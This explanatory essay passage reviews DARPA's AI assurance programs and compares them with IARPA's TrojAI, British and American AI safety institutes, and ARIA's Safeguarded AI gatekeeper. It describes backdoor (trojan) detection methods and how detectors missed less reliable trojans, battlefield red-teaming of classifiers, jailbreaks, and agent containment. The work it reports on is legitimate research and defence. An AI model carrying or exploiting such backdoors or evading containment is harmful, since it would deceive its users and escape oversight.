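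The auditors recommended regular reviews of transition plans, more training for managers, and wider sharing of technical data from completed programs. The Pentagon replied that DARPA's director already discussed transition throughout a program, and that training suited to each program worked better for managers who stayed only a few years. By 2018, DARPA had moved its transition support staff closer to the director but planned no further changes, so GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented. The move may have helped managers find users, but it did not address the complaint about records, and without consistent records it is hard to tell whether the move worked.

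Other Pentagon programs have reported better results. In 2013, GAO looked at programs dedicated to moving technology into use, and on average they reported that over 70% of their projects had made the move. These programs presumably choose technology that is nearly ready, so DARPA should not expect to match them. About a quarter of the projects that made the move went to organisations such as test centres for further development, and most of the programs did not track what happened next. GARD's handover to the CDAO looks similar to those cases.

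More recent auditing has focused on the level above DARPA. In February 2026, GAO reported that the Pentagon's research and engineering office lacks the legal authority to certify the budgets of the Army, Navy and Air Force departments. That authority would help the office ensure that their priorities match its own. A DARPA manager with a promising result therefore can't count on senior research officials to make a service pay for the next stage.

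### What happened to the tools

DARPA planned to pass GARD's results to other parts of the Defense Department during fiscal year 2024, the program's final year, according to budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop. Turek said the CDAO was a good place to send them because it serves the whole department. A military office that needed help could go there for tools, and the CDAO could adapt them to military needs.

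The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has lasted best. Its developers, under the Linux Foundation, were still releasing new versions in 2025. IBM has published HEART, an extension of ART for testing military AI. HEART is part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a CDAO program that funds shared test software.

Armory has had less continuity. After Two Six Technologies wrote a successor, anyone who had built a test on the original had to move to the new library or maintain the old one themselves.

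Kitware, the research software company that built the XAI Toolkit, later developed XAITK-Saliency, a library that produces heat maps for image models. The library is also part of the CDAO's JATIC program. It suits the CDAO's testers, who have the time and the correct answers that XAI's intended users often lacked.

These count as transitions because a military office paid to keep the software useful after DARPA had finished with it. But they meet only half of the third test, which also requires that somebody relied on the output for decisions. A library lets testers run a check but doesn't oblige anyone to act on the result. Better evidence would be a case in which testing with HEART led an office to delay, change or reject a system. The military has good reasons to keep such cases secret, so outsiders may never learn of them.

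Assured Autonomy is the hardest of the three to trace. Its tools came from many separate teams, and its industrial partners could have adopted a method without announcing it. Boeing never intended to put TaxiNet into service, so the taxiing work could pass on techniques but not a finished product. Researchers were still using the program's underwater vehicle as an example in 2026. This suggests that the program's ideas survived in the research literature, which is worthwhile but doesn't amount to use by an office or company.

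GAO's four factors fit this pattern fairly well, but that is weak support for its explanation, because four broad factors are easy to fit to three programs after the event. ART had users before DARPA began to fund it, so there was already some demand, but GARD had no CDAO to work with until its third year. XAI abandoned its common test problems, and Assured Autonomy's final results are not public, so it is hard for a potential buyer to tell whether either program achieved its goals.

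DARPA has had similar trouble with ordinary software. In February 2025, Albon reported in *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* that the agency was pressing the military to adopt tools it had developed in recent years to make software more resilient. Formal methods for ordinary software are older and better established than the proofs about neural networks in Assured Autonomy. If the military has been slow to adopt even the older methods, it will probably take longer to adopt the newer ones.

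Part of the difficulty is that an assurance tool can lose its funding just as the people it was meant for are learning to use it, even when the government is spending heavily on the same subject. DefenseScoop reported that the 2025 budget request left out GARD but included $310 million for AI Forward, a DARPA initiative on trustworthy AI. This was consistent with DARPA's mission of starting new research.

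### SABER

*DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems* (Sherman, 2025) dates the first announcement of Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to 29 January 2025, ten months after Turek described GARD's handover. DARPA wrote on the program's summary page, *SABER*, that the military still had a limited ability to test its AI systems for weaknesses an opponent could exploit, and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield therefore "remain largely unknown".

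SABER is meant to build a model "red team", a group that plays the enemy to show defenders where they are vulnerable. The team will test ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years. DARPA wants to know whether attacks that work in the laboratory also work outdoors, against a complete vehicle. In *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), DARPA said it hoped SABER would lead to regular red-teaming across the Defense Department.

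SABER's program manager is Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel and a professor at West Point. He joined DARPA in August 2023, according to his profile on the agency's website. If he stays until the program ends, he will have been there about four and a half years, which is within the usual range. SABER could avoid the change of manager that all three earlier programs had, partly because it is much shorter, with a single phase of 24 months.

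DARPA took longer to get SABER under contract than it took for any of the three earlier programs. Its award notice for BAE Systems, a defence company, lists a value of $3,888,370 and a date of 1 February 2026, 326 days after the full announcement. GARD, the slowest of the earlier programs, took 292 days. A second SABER award, for about $4.7 million, has the same date. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year SABER contract worth $4 million.

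The delay came between the proposal deadline and the awards, which were 271 days apart. A 43-day government shutdown in October and November 2025 may account for some of the delay. Secrecy may account for more of it, since DARPA required lead contractors to be able to store secret material before they received an award. Two contracts from one program can't show that DARPA has become slower in general.

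The BAE notice also shows one small way DARPA limits its own paperwork. The contract reimburses the company's costs, a choice contracting officers normally have to justify. In January 2020, DARPA's contracting head signed a standing memo that approves such contracts for all the agency's research if the contractor has an adequate accounting system. Officers no longer need to write a memo for each contract. Other agencies might be able to copy this more easily than DARPA's hiring powers.

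SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, an interview with Bastian, describes four stages. The table shows when each would happen if work began on the date of the BAE award.

| Stage | Length | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4 months | February to May 2026 |
| Exercises with a ground vehicle | 9 months | June 2026 to February 2027 |
| Exercises with a drone | 9 months | March to November 2027 |
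| Lessons and documentation | 2 months | December 2027 to January 2028 |

Each set of exercises includes four experiments, at the end of its first, third, sixth and ninth months. On this schedule, two of the four ground-vehicle experiments were due by October 2026. The actual dates may be later, since Kitware did not announce its contract until May.

DARPA's slides for prospective bidders give a formula for scoring the red team:

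R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and money the red team spent on the attack, adjusted to a common scale. The three weights (θ) add up to 1. A higher R means a more effective red team, and DARPA wants R to rise 40% from its starting value by the last experiment in each set.

The team could reach that goal without doing more damage. Suppose the weights are equal, the vehicle keeps 80% of its speed in the first experiment, and T and C both start at 1. R is then 1.07. If the team later gets the same result with 40% less time and money, R rises to 1.5, an increase of 40%. This would be useful to know because enemies are more likely to use cheap, quick attacks. But a reader who saw only the final score might think the team had found a more serious weakness.

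DARPA also called 1/R a stand-in for the security risk, which is backwards as the formula is written. When attacks become cheaper and more damaging, the risk increases, but R goes up and 1/R goes down. This may be a slip on one slide that DARPA has since corrected, but GARD's unreachable targets were a similar mistake.

Outsiders will find SABER harder to judge than GARD. Anyone attending the exercises needs a security clearance, and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish. Secrecy is reasonable for a list of weaknesses in military vehicles, but it also means SABER could succeed or fail without the public finding out.

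### Did GARD fail to reach the field?

DARPA's case for funding SABER can look like an admission that GARD had failed. DARPA had spent more than four years on the problem and announced a handover. A year later, it told bidders that the military was using AI systems without knowing the risks, and that no adequate tools existed for testing them in the field. The slide about the lack of tools includes a picture credited to the website of ART, GARD's best-known tool, so the people planning SABER evidently knew about ART and still thought something was missing.

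But the CDAO could not have answered SABER's question with GARD's tools, however widely it had used them. Armory tests a model on stored images and recordings, whereas a drone in the field also has sensors, communications and other software. On this view, GARD completed the laboratory stage and SABER is the field stage that should follow. DARPA was also trying to attract proposals and support, which gave it a reason to make the gap sound large.

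This more generous reading fits GARD's testing tools well but its defences poorly. When asked whether SABER included defence, DARPA said that it was interested only in assessing vulnerabilities. Making the vehicles more robust is outside the program's scope, although the red team will share what it learns with the vehicles' developers. If SABER finds that a drone is easy to deceive, the developers will need a defence that works outdoors, and finding one was GARD's central aim. They can try the methods in ART, but SABER won't pay anyone to improve them.

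The timing also makes it hard to see the two programs as planned stages of one project. Almost two years passed between Turek's announcement and the first SABER awards. If DARPA had intended the field tests to follow directly, it could have chosen the teams while GARD was still running, and GARD's researchers could have moved straight to the new work. Instead, the field tests had to wait for a new manager to design a program and get it approved, much as GARD had waited for its own.

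SABER has better prospects of a handover than GARD did. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that SABER's partners include the Pentagon's operational test office, US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. These organisations already test systems or look for security weaknesses, so they have a clear use for a red team. The test office listed GARD and Assured Autonomy among its projects in 2022, which suggests a lasting interest in AI assurance. Kitware's involvement also gives SABER some continuity with the earlier programs.

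Even if SABER finishes on time in early 2028, about 14 years will have passed since researchers first fooled a neural network with tiny changes to an image. Contracting for GARD and SABER took less than two of those years in total.

### Do the newer programs cover language models?

SABER does not cover large language models, because DARPA limited it to classifiers. Bastian said that industry was already red-teaming large language models but was paying little attention to older kinds of machine learning used on the battlefield. This division of labour is sensible if companies test their models for the dangers that matter to the military, but a company may have little reason to study how its chatbot performs when a foreign army is trying to mislead it.

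DARPA has begun several other assurance programs since 2023 besides AI Quantified, its program on measuring what AI systems can do. One of them, ASIMOV, deals with the ethics of autonomous weapons and other military systems. An ASIMOV contractor, CoVar (2026), developed software that sets up difficult moral choices and tests how people and algorithms handle them. CoVar's next use for the software is in another DARPA project, on how people's characteristics affect their decisions. DARPA could count that as follow-on development, although the work is still confined to the agency's own projects.

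DARPA's Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) program tries to build systems that are more trustworthy from the start. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports that DARPA objected to the industry's habit of adding reasoning software to a language model after the model is built, because the result usually has weak assurance. CLARA's teams will instead closely combine machine learning with automated reasoning, whose steps a computer can check. Although the program responds to the weaknesses of language models, it mainly aims to develop an alternative to systems built around them.

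AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation, is the clearest example of a program that works on the most advanced models. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a set of slides by the program manager for AI Forge, lists its subjects as interpretability, control and resistance to attack. In January 2026, eight leading AI companies met officials from the military, the intelligence agencies and two civilian science agencies to agree on a research plan. The companies are to provide access to their models, and universities are to do the research.

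By August, AI Forge had 15 challenges for its first round. Several concern agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), including explaining what an agent did, confining it to a secure environment, and intervening while it is running. These challenges are much closer to current worries about AI safety than anything in XAI, Assured Autonomy or GARD, but DARPA took them up fairly late. SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security* reports that university researchers had until 22 June 2026, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, to respond to a request for ideas.

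In the slides, Marge lists "Multi-year, rigid government procurement" as one of the problems that AI Forge should solve, and proposes six-month projects. So a DARPA manager was making much the same complaint as people who doubt that government can do safety research quickly. Shorter projects should help researchers keep up with new models, but they could make handover harder because military offices have to budget far ahead. A team with a useful result after six months might wait years for a military office to pay for it, unless the CDAO has money available or an AI company adopts the work.

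## Is DARPA an exception among government research bodies?

Other government bodies, including some with none of DARPA's special powers, have started safety research about as quickly, going from announcing a program to making awards in seven or eight months. DARPA is more unusual in the freedom it gives its managers and in belonging to a department that can buy what they produce. Attempts to copy it have had mixed results. The intelligence agencies' version ran an AI security program that compares well with GARD, while the homeland-security version lost much of its early staff. Britain's version is funding work on advanced AI but has already changed direction.

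### Why the model might not travel

Sceptics usually point to four features of DARPA that other agencies lack. It is fairly independent of the Pentagon, so a manager can start work that no military office has requested. It can hire outside the civil-service rules. Its leaders expect some programs to fail. And the Pentagon has the money to finish developing a promising technology and then buy it.

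An agency that copies only some of these features may get little from them. Short terms bring in new managers, for example, but the managers can't do much if the department above them chooses the projects. It is hard to tell which features matter most, because DARPA has had most of them for decades. Yerger's *A Case Study on DARPA* treats autonomy and small size as explanations that still need testing.

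Bonvillian's *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones* (2018) explains that the Defense Department often supports a technology from research through prototypes and testing to the first purchase, while the Department of Energy traditionally funds research and leaves the later stages to private companies. Without a government customer, an energy manager with a better battery has to find investors and buyers in a market that already has cheaper batteries.

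In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney (2019) identified the model's main ingredients as flexible administration and managers with real authority to design programs and choose and manage projects. They thought it worked best when the research serves a definite mission, the usual sources of funding leave gaps in the field, and the technology is at the start of its "S-curve". An S-curve describes a technology that improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all.

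AI assurance fits the first two conditions well. It has a clear purpose, and companies had little commercial reason to pay for much of GARD's work. The S-curve condition is harder to judge because a field that is about to take off can look much like one that never will. Researchers have worked on defending image models for more than ten years without finding a lasting solution, and nobody knows whether one exists.

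### What happened to the copies

Cheney and Van Atta name three American agencies that tried to apply the model: IARPA for intelligence, ARPA-E for energy, and the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency (HSARPA).

Congress authorised the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency (HSARPA) in 2002. Its director, David Bolka, told Government Executive (2004) that its work on detecting germs and chemicals might one day lead to a personal device that warns of exposure to flu. But according to Bonvillian, the Department of Homeland Security never set the agency up properly, and many of its early staff left in frustration. Officials tried to re-establish it between 2009 and 2013.

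HSARPA is the sceptics' best case because it resembled DARPA more closely than most copies do. Many of its early staff had come from DARPA, and it had a security mission and a founding law. But its failure shows only that experienced people can't make the model work without their own department's support, not that the model can't work outside the Pentagon.

ARPA-E opened in 2009 and has a better-documented record. By October 2016 it had invested over $1 billion in more than 500 projects, according to the American Institute of Physics. About half of the projects had led to peer-reviewed publications and 13% had led to patents. By February 2017, 74 project teams had attracted more than $1.8 billion in private investment, an average of about $24 million per team, though a few large deals could account for much of the total.

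Comparisons with other companies are more useful than these totals. ITIF, a think tank that opposed closing ARPA-E, found in *ARPA-E* (2017) that the firms the agency funded raised more private money than other clean-energy start-ups. But ARPA-E tries to pick promising firms, so they might have raised more than the others even without its help.

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 start-ups that won ARPA-E money in 2010 with rejected applicants and other clean-energy start-ups. The winners patented more than any comparison group. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than other comparable start-ups.

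The study had only 25 winners, so it could easily have missed a moderate business advantage. Even so, its result is what we would expect if ARPA-E had copied DARPA's way of producing inventions without having the Pentagon to buy them.

ARPA-E also shows how hard it is for a civilian agency to tolerate failure. In 2017, the White House wanted to close the agency, eight years after it opened. A review ordered by Congress found that the agency was not failing and warned that pressure to show quick successes could damage it (Physics Today, *Threatened energy research program gets high marks*). Congress kept the agency going. The reviewers could not say whether the money would have done more good elsewhere, because the data for a full comparison of costs and benefits did not exist (National Academies, *An Assessment of ARPA-E*, 2017).

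Bonvillian is much more confident, concluding from ARPA-E and IARPA that the DARPA model is "now a proven one". But he left out HSARPA, explaining in a footnote that it had been relaunched too recently to judge. Because HSARPA is the copy that went wrong, omitting it makes the model look easier to copy than it is.

### TrojAI, a close match for GARD

IARPA's Trojans in Artificial Intelligence program (TrojAI) began at almost the same time as GARD. IARPA briefed possible bidders on 26 February 2019, 20 days after DARPA's briefing on GARD. TrojAI dealt with one of the threats GARD covered, hidden faults set off by a trigger, which IARPA calls trojans. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but has learned to treat anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

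IARPA published its TrojAI announcement on 2 May 2019 and gave teams 84 days to send proposals. Work began in 2020, at least eight months after the announcement, so the process took about as long as DARPA's or longer. *BadNets*, a well-known early paper on these attacks, had come out in August 2017. TrojAI's start lag was therefore between two and a half and three and a half years, much shorter than GARD's six years.

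In each round of the program, a test team prepared a set of models, some clean and some with trojans. Research teams submitted software to detect the trojans, and the test team ran it on models the researchers had never seen. IARPA posted the results on a public leaderboard. Four organisations outside the research teams, including the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shared the testing.

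This design made it fairly easy to take on new kinds of AI system. TrojAI started with image classifiers and went on to text, game-playing agents, cybersecurity and large language models, which GARD's shared tests never reached. But *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), says the program couldn't start on large language models until Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 and let researchers download it. A round on such models followed in April 2024. The report also lists models with more than seven billion parameters among the gaps the program left, though GPT-3 was already 25 times that size in 2020.

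The teams settled on two ways to find a trojan. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is quick, but it became much less reliable as models grew. Trigger inversion reconstructs the input that sets off the trojan. It worked better on large models but needed far more computing power. Neither approach solved the problem of removing a trojan, and Reese and colleagues warned that defenders could not be sure a repaired model was clean.

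High scores on the leaderboard could also be misleading. For the April 2024 round, the test team included only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams' detectors perfectly separated the models with trojans from the clean ones, scoring 1.0 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University then tried the detectors on 12 models whose trojans worked less often. Scores varied widely, and the worst was close to 0.5.

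That is a very small sample, and detectors from an earlier round on question-answering models declined much less, with a median drop of less than 0.05. But an attacker may be satisfied with a trojan that works only some of the time, particularly if many people use the model. The test team's entry rule had excluded a realistic threat, much as GARD's original rule excluded new attacks.

Reese managed TrojAI, and many of its researchers helped write the final report, so the report is not an independent evaluation. It is still fairly frank. It describes today's largest language models as an unsolved security problem and acknowledges that the program engaged fewer outside researchers than hoped. IARPA published almost 400 pages on what the teams tried and how well it worked, while DARPA does not seem to have published even the final scores for GARD.

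On this evidence, IARPA, which was modeled on DARPA, ran a program, TrojAI, at least as good as DARPA's. But IARPA also has most of DARPA's advantages, including managers on limited terms and wealthy intelligence agencies as customers, so TrojAI is much weaker evidence about what a civilian regulator could do.

### Bodies built differently

The table compares TrojAI and ARIA's Safeguarded AI with programs that are organized differently. The times start from a public announcement, call or statement of plans. They are only roughly comparable, because some of these bodies award grants while others test models themselves.

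| Body or program | Starting point | First award or result | Time | Budget | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI (IARPA) | Announcement, May 2019 | Start of work, 2020 | At least 8 months | – | Managers on limited terms |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US National Science Foundation) | Call, early 2023 | Awards, October 2023 | About 8 months | $20 million planned over two years | Foundation staff with outside reviewers |
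| UK AI Security Institute | Funding for a taskforce, April 2023 | Test results, May 2024 | 13 months | £100 million at the start | Civil servants, with higher pay for technical specialists |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Launch, November 2023 | Test results, November 2024 | 12 months | About $10 million in 2024 | Federal employees within NIST |
| Alignment Project (UK AI Security Institute) | Call, July 2025 | Awards, February 2026 | 7 months | £15 million at launch, £27 million by the first awards | Institute staff with outside experts |
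| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | Published thesis, early 2024 | Program under way, mid-2024 | Roughly half a year | £59 million | Program directors on limited terms |

The National Science Foundation's program is the clearest evidence that DARPA has no great speed advantage in making awards. Its subject was close to Assured Autonomy's, and philanthropic funders supplied some of the money. Proposals for the first round were due in late May 2023, and the foundation announced $10.9 million in awards about five months later. DARPA's three programs took six to eight months from the proposal deadline to the start of work.

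The foundation's officers have less control once a grant begins. They don't usually run a common test every few months or ask teams to compete for the next stage of funding. A researcher with a good idea may prefer that independence, but DARPA's contracts make it easier for a funder to move several teams onto a new kind of model.

The UK AI Security Institute does much of its research itself, so hiring matters more to it than contracting. It grew out of a taskforce the government set up in 2023, and it can pay technical specialists more than most civil servants earn. Its first published tests covered five language models, and simple jailbreaks worked on all of them.

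The American center started with less than a tenth as much money as the British institute. It also took about a year to publish its first test of a leading model, which the two carried out together. One joint report is a modest result, so it doesn't show that the larger budget was wasted.

The center's history also shows that a parent department can change the priorities of an agency that lacks independence. The center opened as the US AI Safety Institute, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it and put more emphasis on standards, American competitiveness and national security. This could have changed the job of a researcher who had joined to work on a long-term safety problem.

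The Alignment Project is the British institute's fund for outside research on making advanced AI systems behave as their developers intend. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million and chose 60 projects in its first round. It is too new for anyone to judge the research, but it shows that a unit inside an ordinary government department can fund alignment work about as quickly as DARPA funded assurance.

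Companies that build advanced AI, including OpenAI, have contributed to the Alignment Project. Their support gives researchers more money, but it also makes the fund partly dependent on companies whose products those researchers may criticise.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is Britain's attempt to copy DARPA. In 2022, Parliament passed the law creating it, and the government gave it an initial £800 million. The law exempts ARIA from freedom-of-information requests and from many of the usual purchasing rules, and ministers can't dissolve it for ten years. Its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, used to direct the DARPA office that ran XAI, Assured Autonomy and GARD.

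ARIA's Safeguarded AI program is the closest test of whether the DARPA model can produce safety research on advanced AI. Its first director, David "davidad" Dalrymple, wanted to put a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI system and the outside world. The AI would propose an action, and the gatekeeper would check it against a mathematical model of the world and a written safety requirement, such as a limit on how much the action could raise the risk of harm compared with doing nothing. Only actions with a valid proof that they met the requirement would go ahead.

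The approach relies on proofs that are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller halves a room's temperature error, e, at every step. Let V = e². After one step, V is (e/2)² = V/4, so it shrinks towards zero. This proof covers every possible starting temperature, including those that nobody has tried in a simulation. Finding a suitable V for a neural network that controls a power grid would be far harder. ARIA proposes that AI search for V and that a small, trusted program check the answer.

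ARIA originally set aside £18 million of the program's £59 million for a single non-profit to develop the machine-learning skills this needed. Its call of 2 April, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), invited applications. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, up to five teams would then get three and a half months of funding to prepare full proposals. The winner was to work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

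ARIA never chose a winner. Dalrymple had found every leading model of the past year more capable than he expected, and he thought AI companies would soon develop most of the necessary skills anyway. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalled telling colleagues he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive at the time agreed on a call soon afterwards.

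ARIA cancelled almost a third of its program in a couple of conversations, less than eight months after inviting applications. Few government funders could do that. The speed hurt the teams, because applications were about to close when ARIA stopped the competition.

The program later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, such as energy networks, to concentrate on cybersecurity, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program since before it began, replaced him. This handover was easier than those at DARPA because Ammann already knew the teams and the reasons for earlier decisions.

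In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program would try to make society more resilient instead. It is building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove that it is correct. People would concentrate on checking the safety requirements and assumptions, because proving that software meets the wrong requirement does not make it safe. The £18 million went to these tools.

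The program responded to faster AI progress much better than GARD did, though its new aim is less ambitious as safety research on advanced AI. A proven firewall could protect a water system from attacks by people or AIs, but it would not stop companies from releasing powerful models without a gatekeeper, the practice Dalrymple had hoped to change.

Dalrymple also wants AI companies to train their models on ARIA's tools, which would make the models better at proving things and the tools more useful. But ARIA can't require them to, and it has no equivalent of the Pentagon as a first customer. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the program ends.

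By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for the tools but still had some to award for applications of them. A call for teams to build secure systems, or to try to break them, was open until 1 July. By August, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for applicants, teams could apply at any time and the program reviewed proposals every quarter. It expected to fund only a few projects and might make no awards in some quarters. As of October 2026 the program has a little over a year left, so its record so far is mainly evidence about how quickly ARIA can change a plan.

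### What would carry over to a state-run laboratory?

DARPA's three assurance programs were largely open and unclassified, universities did much of the work, and nobody needed access to the largest models. This makes them very different from the state-run frontier laboratory that some people argue for, where governments would build the most advanced AI themselves.

The best argument for state ownership is that it would give safety researchers access to unreleased models and their internal activity. TrojAI couldn't study large language models until Meta released one. Its test teams found that a simple program reading a model's internal activity could detect some trojans almost perfectly. Outsiders who can only send questions to a chatbot couldn't try this method. Dalrymple learned how fast AI was improving from models that companies had already released, but a safety team inside a leading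 laboratory might have known months earlier.

Safety researchers need computing power as well as access to a model. To test detectors, TrojAI needed many clean and tampered versions of each kind of model, and its testers found these harder to produce as models grew. Doing the same with a frontier model would take an enormous amount of computing power. A state-run laboratory would have that power, but its safety researchers would have to compete for it with colleagues training the next model.

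Secrecy is the main argument on the other side. A government would want to protect a frontier model from foreign spies, so researchers would probably need security clearances and permission to publish. SABER has similar rules, which may be one reason its first awards took so long. Many of the people who did GARD's best work were students and academics, some of them foreign citizens, who might never get a clearance.

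Secret research can still be fast. Windham and Van Atta, in *Introduction*, list stealth among the military technologies DARPA helped create. Lockheed won the contract for DARPA's first stealth test aircraft in April 1976 and flew the aircraft in December 1977. But the engineers had a measurable goal, making the aircraft hard to see on radar, and one company could do most of the work. AI safety research has fewer agreed measures of success and depends more on outsiders trying to break each other's defences.

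Secrecy can also hide bad decisions. During the Vietnam War, DARPA (then called ARPA) ran Project AGILE, a counterinsurgency program that included early tests of chemical defoliants. Much of it was classified, and it had little outside oversight. If a state-run laboratory owned the model, designed the safety tests and kept the results secret, it would lose the separation between researchers and testers that DARPA and IARPA took care to maintain.

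A frontier laboratory's scale would cause different problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, more than the entire budget of Safeguarded AI. A DARPA manager can end a $4 million award by declining to renew it, but the head of a frontier laboratory would have data centres to fill and perhaps thousands of permanent staff to keep busy. DARPA's special hiring authority covers too few people to staff such a laboratory, so Congress would have to expand it greatly or leave most of its staff under ordinary rules.

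A wealthy customer might not help safety research either. The Pentagon would want the laboratory's models to be reliable, but it would also want them to be better than China's. Safety and capability would have the same budget and director, so safety's share of the money could shrink, as assurance's did at DARPA.

The parts of DARPA's method that worked well for assurance seem easier to keep outside such a laboratory than inside it. A small, separate agency could choose the safety problems, fund universities and companies to work on them for a few years, and pay somebody else to test the results. The laboratory would provide access to its models.

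DARPA's AI Forge is trying something similar with private companies, and the British and American institutes have tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements. A company can withdraw from such an agreement or limit what testers see. A government could give the agency a legal right of access to a state-owned laboratory, but it could also require private companies to grant the same access. State ownership might make that access easier to enforce.
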